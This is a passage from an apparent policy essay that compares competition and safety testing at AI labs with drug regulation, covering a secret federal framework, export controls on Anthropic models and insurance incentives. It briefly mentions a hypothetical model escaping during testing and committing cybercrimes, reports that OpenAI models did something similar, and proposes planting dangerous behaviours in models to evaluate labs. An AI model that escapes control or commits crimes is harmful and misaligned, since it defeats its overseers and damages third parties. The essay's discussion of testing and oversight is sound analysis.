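The federal review is harder to classify. The executive order published in the Federal Register covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models qualify. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date when it announced the finished framework on 3 August.

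The government had already shown in June that it could take a model off the market. Export controls barred Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable and Mythos, DW reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, to tell the government about malicious use of its models and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

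The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also dislikes FDA-style approval, calls this a licensing system in disguise and argues that it is worse than a formal one. The FDA has to give technical reasons, and companies can appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside the talks knows what would have made its models safe enough. One advantage of secrecy is that a company can't train a model to pass tests it hasn't seen. But an unpublished rule works poorly as a minimum standard for testing, because labs can't plan for it and may suspect that rivals have received easier terms.

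### Ordinary accidents and catastrophes

Competition may still make AI models safer in everyday use. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that labs have strong commercial reasons to prevent frequent accidents that hurt their own customers. For example, because chatbots can invent facts, businesses hesitate to use them for important work, and a lab that solved this problem would win customers from its competitors. When products are close substitutes, companies may spend more on this kind of safety than it is worth to society.

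A company can have too little financial reason to prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because it can't lose more than its assets. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $5 million a year is worth buying for society as a whole. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it saves money on average by skipping the precaution. Its customers would probably never notice that it had done so, because there is a 99.9% chance that no disaster happens in ten years.

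Suppose a different fault costs 1,000 customers $1,000 each per year. The total is $1 million, a tenth of the expected loss from the disaster, but the company would hear about this fault constantly and probably fix it first.

Trout thinks the race for market share is a bigger problem for AI than limited assets, since most of the large developers could pay $20 billion in damages. The race leaves labs little time for research into rare disasters, since it brings no reliable commercial advantage. Competition also divides sales among more companies, so each has less revenue to cover the fixed cost of such research. One of his hypothetical catastrophes was a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's models did something similar, though far less damaging, about seven months after his article.

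Trout's evidence that labs neglect these risks is suggestive. He cites press reports of rushed evaluations and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" priority when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measured researchers' preferences, not how labs respond to rivals. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and he recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, although he says the company did not fund the research.

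Drug companies have more reason to check whether a drug works than to look for rare harms. This imbalance is probably greater in AI, where the victims of a disaster may not be customers. So better everyday reliability is poor evidence that a lab tests carefully for catastrophic risks.

### Expectations for AI labs

The effects found in drug studies might run in the same direction at AI labs, but they are unlikely to be the same size because the law and technology differ. Researchers could check the directions against what labs do.

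If AI labs behave like drug companies, competition should make them disclose less and design weaker tests before it leads them to drop whole tests. After a competitor's approval, the companies that Kao studied cut back on reporting results far more than on random assignment. A lab surprised by a rival's launch might publish a less detailed safety report, give its model fewer attempts at each test task, or give outside testers an earlier version of the model. The evidence is moderate for reduced disclosure and thin for weaker test design.

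AI labs could instead cut back on testing before disclosure. The FDA has long set standards for trial design, while the government hardly enforced the rules on publishing results, so drug companies had more freedom to cut back on disclosure. California and New York require AI companies to disclose their safety practices but set no minimum for testing, so labs may keep publishing on schedule while testing less. If testing windows shrink after rivals' launches and the reports stay as prompt and detailed as before, the expectation that disclosure declines first is wrong.

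Rushed testing at AI labs is also likely to cluster before deadlines. FDA reviewers approve many drugs just before their target dates, but researchers disagree about how much harm follows. AI labs face deadlines from product events, financial quarters and, under the federal framework, a limited period of government access. The effect may be weaker at labs because they can postpone a launch more easily than the FDA can change a legal target, but labs have no separate regulator to object if testing looks rushed. The drug evidence gives moderate support for expecting this clustering at AI labs and weak support for expecting harm from it. Researchers could test for harm by comparing models released just before a date the lab had announced in advance with the lab's other models. The expectation of harm would be wrong if the first group needed no more safety fixes per user. A higher rate of fixes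 would show that deadlines have an effect, but wouldn't show whether competition does.

Expert guidance may save time without a detectable rise in harm. Under the FDA's Breakthrough programme, inexperienced companies saved the most time in Phase III, so newer AI labs should gain more than OpenAI or Anthropic from advice early in training. But the drug data provide little evidence about rare harms, which matter most for frontier models. FDA staff could also draw on decades of earlier applications, while AI evaluators have only a few years of experience. The evidence that guidance would have the same effect at AI labs is therefore fairly weak. Researchers could use models with planted dangerous behaviours to compare labs that received early advice with labs that didn't. If the advised labs finished sooner but found fewer of the behaviours, the advice would have saved time but weakened safety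 testing.

The history of drugs most strongly supports the expectation that a visible failure leads a whole industry to test more. Massengill's elixir led to the 1938 law and thalidomide to the 1962 law. After RotaShield failed, the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran far larger trials. But regulators imposed or enforced most of these changes, and people remember the disasters that changed the law better than those that didn't. The support is only moderate for AI labs, which mostly decide for themselves how to respond.

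Labs' first responses have been mixed. Axios reported that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents by August 2026, but OpenAI paused some work and Anthropic didn't. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that OpenAI's pause could guide other companies, and that labs should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period. Labs could respond by testing more thoroughly for escapes and break-ins during development, even if their pre-release testing periods stay the same length. If their reports over the next year show no increase in such tests, the drug industry's experience is a poor guide to how AI labs respond, at least where no regulator compels them to.
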